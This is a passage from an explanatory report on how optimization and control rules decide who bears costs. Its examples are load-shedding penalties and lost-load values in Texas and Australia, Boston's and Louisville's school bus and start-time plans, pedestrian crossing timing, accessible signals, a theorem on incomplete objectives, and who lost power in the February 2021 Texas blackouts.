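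AEMO tries to keep these artificial costs out of the prices people pay. Its *Policy and process documentation* describes how, when a dispatch run breaks constraints, the operator relaxes them and runs the software again, which removes the penalties from the price. AEMO also keeps changing its list of penalties. *Update to Constraint Violation Penalty (CVP) Factors* (McArdle, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the operator added a penalty of 3 for a constraint on minimum system load. It reissued the whole schedule that December.

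### The value of lost load

Planners need a different number, the value of lost load, which estimates how much harm an outage does. They usually express it in dollars per megawatt-hour that customers would have used. Researchers can estimate it by asking customers about hypothetical outages, looking at what customers spend on backup power, dividing economic output by electricity use, or collecting data on losses from real outages.

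Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) used a survey to estimate the value of lost load for ERCOT, which operates the grid for most of Texas. Each respondent considered eight outages that varied by season, length and whether there was a warning. Businesses estimated how much each outage would cost them, while households said whether they would pay a given one-off fee for a service that would keep their power on.

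| Length of outage | Households | Small businesses | Medium and large businesses | Average for ERCOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $3,964 | $666,907 | $22,721 | $35,685 |
| 4 hours | $2,039 | $253,454 | $8,064 | $13,340 |
| 16 hours | $1,091 | $239,280 | $9,463 | $13,581 |

The figure for small businesses is so large because all these values are per megawatt-hour. If an outage costs a shop $2,000 in an hour when it would have used 3 kWh, the loss works out to about $667,000 per MWh. A household that would have used 2 kWh in that hour would pay about $8 to keep its power on.

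The average weights each group by how much electricity it uses. Based on the one-hour figures, small businesses can use only about 2% to 5% of the electricity. If households use 30% to 50%, losses at small businesses such as shops and offices still make up more than half of the $35,685. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about $25,000 to $53,000.

Household losses get a low value partly because willingness to pay depends on income. A family that can't spare $50 to keep a fridge running may lose more from spoiled food, relative to what it has, than a family that could easily pay. Brattle acknowledges that low answers may reflect a lower ability to pay. It reweighted the responses so that poorer households, rural customers, people who work from home and households with medical needs for power counted in proportion to their numbers. Reweighting corrects for having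 too few poor people in the sample, but it doesn't make their answers a better measure of harm.

The survey excluded some people because every invitation came by email, and respondents had to pay the electricity bill and have lived in their home for at least a year. Only 3.4% of the households contacted and 1.2% of the businesses completed it. Those businesses included just 36 large ones, so Brattle had to add 26 responses from a separate survey. The survey also can't easily capture losses that spread to others, such as when a supplier's closure halts its customers' work. Brattle warns planners not to rely on its estimates for outages of one to three days, which rules out using them for a disaster like Texas's in February 2021.

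The national tool for such estimates, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's (LBNL) outage-cost calculator, has a similar gap. LBNL's *Release of Updated ICE Calculator* (2025) explains that LBNL builds the tool from surveys of customers whose utilities sponsor the work. A newer version, described in LBNL's *ICE Calculator Version 2.0 and 2.2 Comparison*, draws on many more responses and seven more factors, but it still uses those customers' answers to estimate costs for customers of other utilities.

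Texas regulators adopted the $35,685 figure in August 2024, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. It is used mainly to decide how much reliability is worth buying. At that value, preventing 100 MWh of lost supply a year justifies spending up to about $3.6 million a year, compared with only about $400,000 at the household value.

Brattle also offered a higher figure, $61,394, which excludes large customers connected directly to the high-voltage transmission grid. Utilities rarely cut these customers off, even in long and deep shortages, so including them pulls the average below the value for customers who do lose power. ERCOT replied that it knew of no other region that calculates the value this way and that the question went beyond its instructions. Brattle has the better argument when the figure is used to judge investments that prevent load shedding, as long as utilities keep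 sparing those large customers.

Market prices don't reflect the full estimated harm to customers from a shortage. In modelling for ERCOT, Aurora (2025) assumed a cap on offers of $5,000 per MWh, about a seventh of the surveyed value. A generator deciding whether to build a plant for rare shortages can therefore expect to earn much less per MWh than the estimated harm.

Nobody should use the surveyed values to choose whom to cut off. Software that minimized total losses at these values would cut households first, then large businesses, and small shops last, and its objective would give more weight to people who can pay more.

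### How load shedding works

In practice, three decisions determine who loses power. The grid operator first works out how many megawatts the system is short. It then gives each local utility a share, typically in line with the utility's share of peak demand. Finally, the utility chooses which circuits to switch off. A circuit is a line from a substation that may supply hundreds or thousands of customers. Utilities usually leave on the circuits that serve hospitals and other critical customers, and rotate the cuts among the rest. (If a failure is too sudden for any of this, automatic relays cut off preselected circuits within seconds.)

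Each circuit that a utility protects from cuts makes the cuts longer for the others. Suppose a utility supplies 138 MW of the 230 MW in the earlier example, or 60%, so its share of the 30 MW shortfall is 18 MW. If it protects circuits carrying a third of its demand, the other circuits carry 92 MW, and each must be off for about 12 minutes an hour. If it protects two-thirds, the other circuits carry 46 MW, and each must be off for about 23 minutes an hour.

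Protecting whole circuits is also a crude way to protect people. A home next to a hospital may keep its power because it shares the hospital's circuit, while someone who needs a breathing machine may live on a circuit with no protection. Some of Brattle's respondents reported that losing power would endanger life. Brattle thought many of them might be on protected circuits but could not verify this.

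The dispatch objective doesn't control these choices. A city that wanted to protect people with medical equipment would need to change the utility's list of circuits, because raising the penalty for unserved power in the dispatch software wouldn't help them.

### Who sets the rules

In most organized US markets, companies and other members of the grid operator debate and vote on rule changes in committees. The operator then files the change as part of its tariff, the legal document that sets its terms of service, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides whether to approve it. FERC has approved PJM tariff changes that give market participants more information about penalty prices for lines, according to RTO Insider's *security constrained economic dispatch (SCED)*, a trade-news page. The committees also decide what counts as a legitimate cost. In August 2025, PJM presented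 one committee with a proposal to limit certain plants to cost-based offers, RTO Insider reported.

PJM's members vote in five sectors in its senior committees. Four represent generators, transmission owners, distributors and other suppliers, and the fifth represents customers. Households don't vote, but state consumer advocates can vote on their behalf in the customers' sector, where large industrial users also vote. Anyone may object when FERC considers a tariff, but by then the members have already shaped the proposal, and few households could follow an argument about penalty prices.

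Australia's National Electricity Rules require the market operator, AEMO, to consult on its penalty schedule. People can comment on the values AEMO proposes but can't veto them. One consultation page, for example, shows AEMO proposing a value of 9 for a new one-second reserve service.

Western Australia has a separate market with useful disclosure rules. Under its *Urgent Changes to the Dispatch Algorithm*, AEMO may change the software immediately if grid security requires it, but must publish the change and the reason. If the problem is not temporary, AEMO must also propose a formal amendment. It used this power to adjust a penalty in December 2025. AEMO must also report every quarter which kinds of constraint the software relaxed, and how often. Outsiders can therefore check how the ranking worked in practice, which a published list of penalties alone would not show.

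In Texas, the Public Utility Commission has the final say over ERCOT's rules, though the legislature can overrule both. ERCOT's committees still do much of the technical work. For example, under a state rule in the Texas Register (2026), when a large customer wants to share a site with an existing power plant, ERCOT has 120 days to study the plan, and the commission then has 60 days to approve it, attach conditions or refuse. Commenters on the draft included utilities, the generating company Calpine, the Data Center Coalition and Conservative Texans for Energy Innovation.

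### Cutting off data centres first

Texas has started to reverse the old practice of sparing the largest customers. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, requires data centres and other large, non-critical users on the transmission grid to accept cuts during load shedding, according to Utility Dive. It also creates a voluntary programme in which users of 75 MW or more (equivalent to 37,500 homes using 2 kW each) can reduce demand or switch to backup generators when asked.

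The legislature was responding to a surge in requests to connect. By October 2025, large users had asked to connect 205 GW, up from 56 GW a year earlier, and data centres made up 70% of the total (Brown, Gerbas and Irvin, *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects in Texas*, 2025). Developers will not build all of this, and part of the new regime is meant to identify which requests are serious. Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reports that one consultancy, whose clients plan more than 9 GW, suggested a deposit of $3,000 per megawatt. In June 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a new process for handling the requests (*PUCT approves new ERCOT process to manage electricity requests from data centers*, 2026).

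An early test of the law concerned a data centre beside the Goodnight wind farm. On 23 July 2026, the commission required the data centre to be able to shed its full load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, and to have a physical breaker that can disconnect it if necessary. According to the law firm White & Case, the data centre gets no compensation for these cuts and may not join any programme that pays customers to reduce demand. Ensign, one of the companies involved, objected to the ban on paid programmes. Utility Dive reported that the commission largely adopted ERCOT's conditions and declined to make an exception for the project. The companies won one concession, which requires ERCOT to give at least 60 minutes' notice "when practicable".

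Developers can reasonably complain that they aren't paid for cutting demand, since other customers can earn money by offering to use less and a data centre's cuts help the grid just as much. But the state would be paying for cuts it already requires as a condition of connecting. A new data centre also adds to the demand that makes shortages more likely, so its owner has a weaker claim to payment than an existing customer.

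The surveyed outage costs are only weak evidence for sparing data centres ahead of households. Medium and large businesses lose nearly six times as much per megawatt-hour as households in a one-hour outage, but the business average covers everything from offices to factories, and the household figure partly measures income. A data centre with working backup generators may lose very little, while one without them could interrupt services that other people depend on. The harm from disconnecting data centres therefore depends heavily on how carefully the state decides which users are "non-critical".

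ERCOT's chief operating officer, Woody Rickerson, has presented the law as a reason to build data centres in Texas, because clear rules let grid operators connect them quickly. Investors may well accept occasional power cuts in return for an earlier connection. Companies have objected more strongly to a requirement that data centres and cryptocurrency miners stay connected through brief disturbances. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reports that the commission approved the requirement 5–0, and that tech companies said it could cost them billions of dollars. ERCOT is concerned that if many of these facilities disconnect at once, they could set off further failures.

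A data centre must therefore disconnect when ERCOT orders it to, but not whenever its own equipment detects a brief fault. The 30-minute limit may be too long if a large power plant fails suddenly. Operators may have only a few minutes to reduce demand, and may still have to cut off ordinary circuits before the data centre has finished shutting down.

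## What happened when cities optimized school hours and bus routes?

A school district that is short of buses can change when its pupils need them, an option that a grid operator mostly lacks with its customers. If schools start at different times, one bus can serve several of them in a morning. Boston used an optimizer to choose those times in 2017, and Louisville, Kentucky, did so for the school year that began in August 2023. Boston's superintendent withdrew the plan within weeks, before it took effect. Louisville went ahead, and some pupils got home at nearly 10 p.m. on the first day, according to WDRB's *JCPS responds to audit that blamed district, bus route service*.

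### How Boston chose its start times

In the winter of 2016, Boston Public Schools launched a competition to find a better way of planning bus routes. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. Bertsimas, Delarue and colleagues (2020) describe the algorithm in *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. It assigns pupils to stops, combines the stops into routes and then assigns buses to the routes. The district cut its fleet by 7% with it in the summer of 2017. (Two of the paper's five authors worked for the district.)

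Setting school hours was harder than routing buses. Suppose three schools need 10 buses each and a bus takes an hour to complete a run. If all three start at 8:30, the district needs 30 buses. If they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, the same 10 buses can serve all of them. The saving depends on which schools can share a bus, so the best start time for one school depends on when the others start. With 125 schools and only three possible start times, there are more than 10⁵⁹ timetables.

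Cost was also only one of the aims. Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, in *Optimizing schools’ start time and bus routes*, describe the task as estimating what a timetable does to transport costs and reconciling that with competing objectives. Boston wanted later starts for teenagers, whose body clocks make early mornings hard. It also wanted fewer young children leaving school after 4 p.m. A much simplified score for such a timetable, with lower being better, would be:

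score = w₁ × buses needed + w₂ × teenagers starting before 8:00 + w₃ × young children leaving after 4:00

The weights determine how many extra buses the district would pay for to spare a given number of teenagers an early start. If it won't pay for any, some students still have to start early. In Boston, those students were young children. Officials said they had to move elementary schools earlier to limit transport costs, GBH (2017) reported.

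### What the plan would have changed

The plan gave new hours to 105 of the city's 125 schools, and some schools for younger children would have started at 7:15, according to WBUR (2017). Three schools in one neighbourhood would have started at least two hours earlier, Jamaica Plain News reported.

Superintendent Tommy Chang also defended the plan as fairer. Under the existing hours, 10% of white elementary pupils started before 8 a.m., compared with 31% of Black pupils and 27% of Latino pupils. Under the new hours, just under half of each group would have started that early, GBH (2017) reported. The plan would have nearly closed the 21-point gap between white and Black pupils, but by making early starts more common in every group, including among Black and Latino pupils, who already had higher rates.

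Equal hours also don't cost every family the same. A child who starts at 7:15 needs care from early afternoon, and parents objected that the district was passing the cost of after-school care to them. The objective included the bus budget but apparently not childcare, so families may have paid for part of the district's saving. This helps explain how the Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, could argue that a plan with equal percentages would disproportionately harm families of colour, as Metro reported.

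### Why Boston withdrew it

The School Committee, which governs the district, approved the change unanimously in early December 2017, before citywide meetings about it took place. On 22 December Chang cancelled the plan, writing that the shifts "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The district promised to gather wider input before trying again, according to WHDH. Chang left the following June, and WBUR's *Boston Public Schools Superintendent Tommy Chang Stepping Down* (2018) listed the start-time plan among the controversies of his three-year tenure.

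The objective's main aim was reasonable. The American Academy of Pediatrics has recommended since 2014 that middle and high schools start no earlier than 8:30 a.m. But omitting childcare was a real fault, and changing the weights on the objective's three terms wouldn't have fixed it.

Another explanation, less flattering to the protesters, is that the plan's aims were sound but the people it would hurt were better organized than those it would help. Some evidence supports this. Chang was speaking to a mostly white group of parents when he made the case about race, and the protests preserved a timetable under which Black children were three times as likely as white children to start early. Dimitris Bertsimas, who led the MIT team, later told an audience that "when your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture", according to K-12 Dive. But the opposition went beyond well-off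 parents. *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reported that it also included civil rights groups and the City Council's president, Michelle Wu.

The best single explanation is that the plan put too little value on leaving people's days alone. If it had any limit on how far a school's hours could move, that limit was at least two hours. A planner can add the missing term in two ways:

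- as a constraint, such as |new start − old start| ≤ 60 minutes for every school
- as a cost, such as w₄ × Σ pupils × (new start − old start)²

The second version squares the change, so one two-hour move counts as much as sixteen half-hour moves at schools of the same size. The optimizer would therefore make small changes at many schools before making a large change at one.

Both versions leave two problems. One father told WHDH that a 2 p.m. dismissal would make it very hard for his wife to go back to work. That difficulty recurs every afternoon, however gradually the school reaches the new time, so the objective needs a separate term for it. Limiting change also protects families who already have good hours, and in Boston white families were more likely than others to have them. To correct that, a district has to allow some large schedule changes, and it could spend part of the bus savings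 on after-school care for the children affected.

Another option is to leave school hours unchanged. *Rural School Bus Routing and Scheduling* (2025) says many districts can't follow the paediatricians' advice, partly because of the social costs of changing start times, and proposes minimizing pupils' total travel time instead. A teenager whose ride is 20 minutes shorter can sleep 20 minutes longer without any other family changing its schedule.

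Boston kept the routing algorithm. Route Fifty (2019) reported that Boston staff adjust the software's routes, partly because a 70-passenger bus can't make the U-turns that an ordinary map app suggests.

### The same supplier in Louisville

INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies* reports that publicity from Boston led to commercial software from Dynamic Ideas, a company Bertsimas founded. The company traded as AlphaRoute, and John Hanlon, Boston's former chief operating officer for schools, became its chief executive. In 2021 Jefferson County Public Schools (JCPS), Louisville's district of about 93,000 pupils, hired the company without competitive bidding.

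The fullest account of what followed is Prismatic Services' *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, an audit the district commissioned. JCPS had ended the previous school year with 731 bus routes. Its staff expected to have only about 550 drivers in August, and they expected a new school-choice scheme to require 100 to 125 more routes. Prismatic found no sign that staff had given the school board either forecast before the board approved the changes. The district introduced the scheme, new school hours and new routes on the same day.

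AlphaRoute's questionnaire asked JCPS how far any school's start time could move. A limit on those changes might have saved Boston's plan. JCPS answered, "Ideally 1 hour, but can possibly start analysis with no constraints." When asked what share of schools could change, it wrote "100% to start".

The supplier, AlphaRoute, stated a narrower objective than the district had. JCPS asked for greater efficiency to give pupils later starts, less crowded buses and shorter rides. AlphaRoute's reply began with "reduce bus count" and covered start times, but omitted crowding and ride length. Only some teenagers got later starts. Of 62 middle and high schools, 28 still started before 8:30, and Prismatic found that several of these could probably have swapped times with nearby elementary schools.

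To get more out of each bus, the plan gave most buses different runs in the morning and afternoon. AlphaRoute believed this would cut the number of buses by 10%. But the fleet drove 45% more miles in December 2023 than in December 2022, and some interviewees said that drivers were routinely working up to 12 hours a day. The school-choice scheme probably accounts for some of the extra mileage.

### Guesses that became settings

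Several of the district's answers about timing ended in a question mark. AlphaRoute then replaced them with more optimistic figures:

| Setting | District's answer | AlphaRoute's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time per stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time per pupil | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the opening bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Arrival before dismissal | Ideally 15–20 minutes | 0 minutes |
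| Longest ride | Formerly 60 minutes, since extended | 70 minutes, or 90 for magnet schools |

(Magnet schools are specialized schools that draw pupils from across the district.)

A bus on a run with 10 stops and 50 pupils spends about 18 minutes standing still by the district's figures and about 9 by AlphaRoute's. If the district's estimates were right and the schedule had no other slack, a bus would finish its first run 9 minutes late, its second 18 and its third 27. Most buses had three or more runs in the morning, and more than half had at least four in the afternoon. Nobody seems to have known which figures were right, although a few drivers could have found out in a week by timing their stops.

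The planners didn't know how many children rode the buses either. One leader told Prismatic that the district relied on "gut feeling". The district gave AlphaRoute a list of all eligible pupils, whose number Prismatic puts at about 62,700. Drivers counted 51,109 riders in December 2023. Some families may have given up on the buses by then, but a state figure for the previous year was similar. Roughly a fifth of the places were therefore for children who didn't ride. Anne Arundel County in Maryland, with slightly more eligible pupils and a larger area, used 519 buses, compared with Louisville's 564. It had checked actual ridership and assigned more pupils to some buses than they had seats.

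The routes also left out children who needed a bus. They missed two schools almost entirely, special education pupils at five schools, and about 1,500 pupils whom the new scheme allowed to stay at their old schools. AlphaRoute had not asked in its questionnaire how long it takes to load a wheelchair.

### Who was to blame for the extra stops

AlphaRoute blamed the failure on about 5,000 stops that it said had appeared in the system after it delivered the routes, often without updated travel times. The total rose 15%, from 33,363 to 38,389, and that many unscheduled stops would make buses late on any timetable. Prismatic replied that the district had needed the extra stops to fix AlphaRoute's omissions, and its estimates of those fixes add up to 5,018 stops.

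The match is weaker than it looks, because about 3,000 of those stops come from assuming that each of the 1,500 missing pupils needed their own stop in the morning and another in the afternoon, when some could surely have shared. Neither the company nor the district could give Prismatic a breakdown of the real additions. AlphaRoute's argument better explains how the errors spread than why the district had to edit the routes by hand in the last weeks of summer.

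The two sides also dispute the delivery date. Prismatic says final routes arrived around 17 July, although JCPS had expected most of them in March. According to Louisville Public Media (2024), AlphaRoute says it delivered a final product in May and that the district then asked for an entirely new solution with new data. Either way, the district had about three weeks to check the version it used.

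### The warnings before 9 August

The transportation director had asked months earlier to join the planning, but leaders had refused. When route coordinators finally saw the routes in July, they worked 35 days in a row trying to fix them. In Prismatic's later survey, 77% of principals said they had serious concerns when they first saw their schools' routes. A representative of the drivers' union also warned the leadership.

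According to the audit, several days before term leaders had a report listing more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late. When staff at one school pointed out that some buses would arrive more than an hour after dismissal, central office essentially told them to see what happened on the first day.

On 9 August, 68% of recorded morning arrivals came after the bell. The share was 45% at schools starting at 7:40, 74% at 8:40 and 82% at 9:40, as expected when one late run delays the next. The tracking data are imperfect because the district had not properly set up the location boundaries around schools, but false readings are unlikely to account for so many late buses. WDRB reported that JCPS cancelled school for a week.

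### What Louisville has done since

JCPS bought new routing software from another company, Edulog, within a week of the failure. Months later, children were still getting home around dinner time, according to WDRB. Superintendent Marty Pollio accepted most of the audit's findings but called some of its conclusions inaccurate, WHAS11 reported. Louisville Public Media (2024) reported that the district's formal response also rejected the auditor's suggestion that staff had not been working on new routes, and said the work had gone on since August 2023.

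The district then cut transport to magnet schools. Board member James Craig told WHAS11 that the district didn't have enough staff to carry every pupil who wanted a ride. Prismatic had called this option inequitable and pointed to districts that pick up magnet pupils at shared hub stops. Craig was right about the shortage, but cutting whole categories of trips hurts families without a car most, and hub stops would have kept a ride available to some of them.

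By August 2026 JCPS had moved families to Edulog's bus-tracking app, which some parents said caused confusion on the first day of term (Essex, *JCPS parents face first-day frustrations with new bus tracking app*). The same month, the district blamed a mapping error for moving a sixth grader's stop to an unsafe road. It moved the stop back less than 24 hours after a television station reported the family's concerns (Schanie, *JCPS blames mapping error for moving 6th grader's bus stop*). These failures were much smaller than those of 2023, but families should be able to get a bus stop corrected without a reporter's help.

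### Testing, phasing in and falling back

Boston's families could judge their plan by reading it, since anyone can see what a 7:15 start would do to a household, and they had about nine months before it took effect. Louisville's families got their stops and routes 16 days before term, and parents couldn't see the worst faults, such as allowing only 30 seconds per stop. Drivers and route coordinators could have spotted those faults, which is why excluding them did so much harm. A full rehearsal would also have exposed the delays. Drivers in Kentucky held one before the 2026 school year (Acevedo, 2026, *Kentucky School Bus Drivers Rehearse 640 Routes Ahead of New School Year*).

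JCPS had once planned to phase in the new hours, starting with a small number of schools in August 2022. It dropped that plan and instead changed everything together a year later. Phasing in a change can make a system harder to run, however. The district introduced school choice grade by grade, so buses had to serve the old and new school boundaries at the same time. Changing a few schools completely would have limited the damage from a mistake without requiring the district to run two systems on the same streets.

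Boston could easily fall back on its old timetable because it was still running. Louisville had no backup plan, and it could not have returned to the previous year's routes. It had 550 drivers for 731 routes, so about a quarter would have had no driver. The district needed a smaller service that it could staff, with an agreed order for dropping trips, much as grid operators rank their constraints before a shortage. It decided which trips to drop only after the failure, when it cut the magnet school buses.

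## What happens to people the metric leaves out?

Boston's timetable apparently had no term for childcare, and Louisville's first routes left out about 1,500 pupils entitled to a bus. Both plans had an omitted group: people whom a controller affects but whose burdens appear in neither its objective nor its constraints. Omission doesn't always hurt people. A theorem from AI research gives conditions under which it does, but real infrastructure meets them only some of the time.

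### The omitted-quantity theorem

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who relies on a machine to improve the world. The person values L things and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one thing means less of another. The machine's objective includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L.

Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, everything its objective omits ends up at its lowest possible level. This follows because, if some omitted quantity were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise something its objective includes, and score higher, so it would not yet have settled.

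Suppose a traffic signal has 60 seconds of green per cycle to divide between drivers and pedestrians, and the controller is set to maximize only drivers' benefit. Each group's benefit is the square root of the seconds it gets, so the first few seconds add the most benefit.

| Green for drivers | Green for pedestrians | Controller's score | Benefit to both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 40 s | 4.5 | 10.8 |
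| 30 s | 30 s | 5.5 | 11.0 |
| 50 s | 10 s | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 60 s | 0 s | 7.7 | 7.7 |

The controller's score rises at every step. The combined benefit also rises at first, because drivers started with too little green time, but then it falls. A city that evaluated the controller after the first step would have concluded that it worked.

The second theorem concerns how bad things can get. Write U(s) for the total value of a state s, and C(s) ≤ 0 for the limit on resources. Optimizing any incomplete objective eventually pushes U below any level u one cares to name, under two conditions:

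- For every u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad on balance.
- At least one omitted quantity can fall far enough.

The signal example fails the second condition. Green time can't go below zero, so the benefit stops falling at 7.7.

The theorem also doesn't apply if the groups' interests coincide. In the model, every quantity uses up the shared resource, but pedestrians who cross alongside moving traffic benefit when that traffic gets more green time. At London's quiet crossings, keeping the signal green for pedestrians by default barely delayed drivers, so making people wait would have done little to improve an optimizer's results. Those waits came from neglect, which is usually easier to fix.

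A constraint can also protect an omitted group. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine must leave every uncounted quantity exactly where it was, and its objective values the counted ones correctly, any gain in its score is a real gain. Real controllers mostly offer a weaker protection, a guaranteed minimum or floor. With a floor of 7 seconds for pedestrians, the controller in the example would give them exactly 7 and drivers 53, for a combined benefit of 9.9. When green time is scarce, the omitted group gets only the floor, so its green time depends on where someone set that floor.

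People can also keep revising the objective. In the example, they would count drivers until both groups had 30 seconds, then switch to counting pedestrians. The paper proves that a series of such revisions improves the outcome if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how often people step in, and each time optimizes whatever is then worth most per unit of resource. But the people in the model can observe every quantity, including the ones they left out, which cities and utilities often can't do.

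### How fast crossing times assume people walk

At British pedestrian crossings, the minimum crossing time depends on an assumed walking speed, typically 1.2 metres per second. Webb, Bell and colleagues (2017), in *Crossing the road in time*, analysed 31,015 timed walks by 10,249 people in England aged 60 or over. Only 10% of the walks reached 1.2 metres per second.

In *Why didn't the senior citizen cross the road?*, Western, Withall and colleagues (2025) studied people over 65 who already had some difficulty moving about. The participants' average walking speed was 0.77 m/s, and 17 of the 1,110 reached 1.2 m/s. The paper cites an earlier study of the general population over 65, in which 16% of men and 7% of women reached that speed.

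These figures show that most older people can't comfortably walk at the design speed. More than half of the group that Western and colleagues studied would have had to walk at least 50% faster than usual. Older people's usual pace may be somewhat slower than measured, because Webb and colleagues had speeds for only 74% of the possible tests, and the people with no recorded speed tended to be poorer and less healthy. The figures don't mean that nine in ten older people are still in the road when the cars start, because both studies measured usual pace over a few metres and many people could hurry. Some British crossings also have sensors that hold traffic until the road is clear.

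The shortfall is also greater among poorer people. At age 60, the richest fifth of men had a 14.8% chance of walking fast enough, compared with 2.7% for the poorest fifth. For women, the figures were 8.4% and 1.5%. Poorer older people also rely more on walking, since 58% of the poorest fifth had access to a car, compared with 96% of the richest.

A city can fix this by changing the assumed walking speed, which is a setting, without giving the controller a new objective. Western and colleagues suggest designing for 0.7 m/s, which would lengthen the green signal on a 5-metre crossing from 4.2 seconds to about 7. The added time is 3% of a 90-second cycle, and it is used only in cycles when someone crosses. On a 15-metre road, the same change adds about 9 seconds, or 10% of the cycle, and drivers would notice. A city could reserve the extra time there for people who need it. Singapore gives older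 and disabled people a pass that they tap on a reader at the crossing to get more time. The pass doesn't help people who haven't applied for one, so a sensor that tracks slow walkers would be better where a city can afford it.

Seattle's adaptive signals did not count pedestrians at all. The walking-speed assumption is a subtler omission, because the controller does allow pedestrians time to cross, but too little for those who walk slower than the assumed speed.

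### Signals that blind pedestrians can't use

A shorter wait is little use to a blind pedestrian if only a lit walking figure shows that it has ended. Changing the weights in the controller's objective can't fix this, because the signal lacks an output the pedestrian can hear or feel. An accessible pedestrian signal provides a tone for finding the button, a raised arrow pointing along the crossing, and a distinct sound when the walk signal starts.

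Without an accessible pedestrian signal, blind pedestrians listen for the traffic beside them to start moving. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023), describes how unreliable this is. Quiet electric cars make it harder, and so does the leading pedestrian interval, which shows the walk signal several seconds before the cars alongside get a green light. The interval makes sighted pedestrians more visible to turning drivers. But blind pedestrians, who start when they hear the cars, lose those seconds and step out when drivers may no longer expect anyone. A change that helps pedestrians in general can therefore put blind pedestrians at greater risk, much as the theorem would predict.

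Blind residents sued New York and Chicago, and federal courts found that both cities had violated the Americans with Disabilities Act and the Rehabilitation Act. Chicago had argued that its traffic signals were separate facilities, not a public service. On that view, plaintiffs would have had to show that the lack of an accessible signal at a particular junction kept them from some other city programme. The court rejected the argument and noted that Chicago had been planning accessible signals for fifteen years.

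Courthouse News reported New York's remedy, and the law firm Proskauer, which represented the Chicago plaintiffs, described Chicago's. Each court appointed an independent monitor. The monitors' latest findings are in Schilling's *Fourth Annual Report of the Independent Monitor* (2026) and Shaw's *Independent Monitor Annual Report* (2026).

| | New York | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | October 2020 | March 2023 |
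| Accessible junctions at the time | Under 5% of about 13,200 | At most 30 of about 2,841 |
| Remedy | 10,000 within ten years, all by 2036 | 71% within ten years, all by the end of 2040 |
| Progress | 3,961 (28%) by the end of 2025 | 165 (6.1%) by mid-2026 |
| Junctions where the monitor found a fault | 93% of 30 | All 103 |

The lawsuits worked. New York equipped 3,000 junctions in four years, against a target of 2,500. Chicago equipped 78 in its first year under the order, more than twice as many as it had before the ruling. Many of the 103 that Shaw inspected predate the order. The faults still matter, though, because a signal too quiet to hear doesn't help a blind pedestrian.

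The New York court set yearly targets for the number of junctions to be equipped, but that metric did not measure whether the devices were well placed. Schilling concludes that the city met its early targets partly by pursuing "quantity at the expense of compliance". Crews fixed devices to existing poles, even badly placed ones. On Staten Island, 75% of the junctions equipped in 2023 had two devices on the same pole or within 10 feet of each other, which makes it harder to tell which crossing a sound belongs to. After the court ruled in May 2024 that the city could not treat national guidance on placement as optional, that share fell to 51% and then 20%.

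Installation slowed as quality improved. The city equipped 716 junctions in 2025, short of its target of 900, and it expects to miss the 2026 target as well. To reach 10,000 by the end of 2031, it would have to equip about 1,000 a year. A dispute with all three of its main contractors is probably slowing the work too.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York responded by adding constraints. Its *Order* (2026) bars the city from departing from the guidance merely to save money. The city must also inspect every device of a make that people often found too quiet, half of them by the end of 2026. City staff had agreed to turn those devices up in July 2025 but hadn't done it.

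### Who lost power in Texas in February 2021

The Texas blackouts raise a different problem: the rule for deciding who kept power did not mention the people it may have disadvantaged. Early on 15 February 2021, extreme cold shut down power plants across the state, and ERCOT ordered utilities to cut demand. The cuts peaked at 20,000 MW. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 died, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*, a joint inquiry by the federal energy regulator and NERC, which sets US grid reliability standards.

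Utilities tried to rotate the cuts while sparing circuits with critical sites, as they usually do in load shedding. The cuts were so deep that Oncor, which serves Dallas, soon could not rotate them, and outages planned to last minutes went on for much longer. Neighbourhoods that shared a circuit with a hospital kept their power. The Texas Tribune (2021) reported that such facilities are less common in poor areas and in mostly Black and Hispanic ones. *Texas grid crisis exposes environmental justice rifts* (Skibell, 2021) reports that downtown Austin kept its power because of a medical centre, city hall and other critical buildings, while the historically Black and Latino east side was dark. Households that depended on medical devices could register with their utility, but the law entitled them only to advance notice of a cut.

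**Measuring the outages from space.** Utilities' public figures covered whole counties, so Shah et al. (2023), in *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm*, used satellite images of lights at night. They divided Texas into squares about 450 metres across and worked out how bright each one normally was from 13 months of images. After removing cloudy readings and correcting for light reflected by snow, they calculated a score for each square:

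z = (brightness during the storm − normal brightness) / normal variation

They counted a square as blacked out if z was −1.6 or lower, the cut-off that best matched utilities' county totals. They then matched the results to census areas that typically had fewer than 2,000 people. The method did well against independent data. In Houston, voltage sensors confirmed an outage in 89% of the places it marked as blacked out, although it missed about a quarter of the places where the sensors showed an outage.

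Areas with many minority residents were 1.5 to 3 times as likely to lose power as predominantly white ones. In the fifth of areas with the highest minority share, 33% of people were without power, compared with 18% to 19% in the whitest fifth.

The share of people without power was about the same in rich and poor areas, at 22% to 24%. But once the researchers accounted for race, county and other factors, the odds of an outage unexpectedly rose by about 8% for every extra $10,000 of median household income. The increase was concentrated in areas with many minority residents. In their model, the chance of an outage was 70% to 80% in the wealthiest of these areas, compared with 30% to 35% in the wealthiest white areas.

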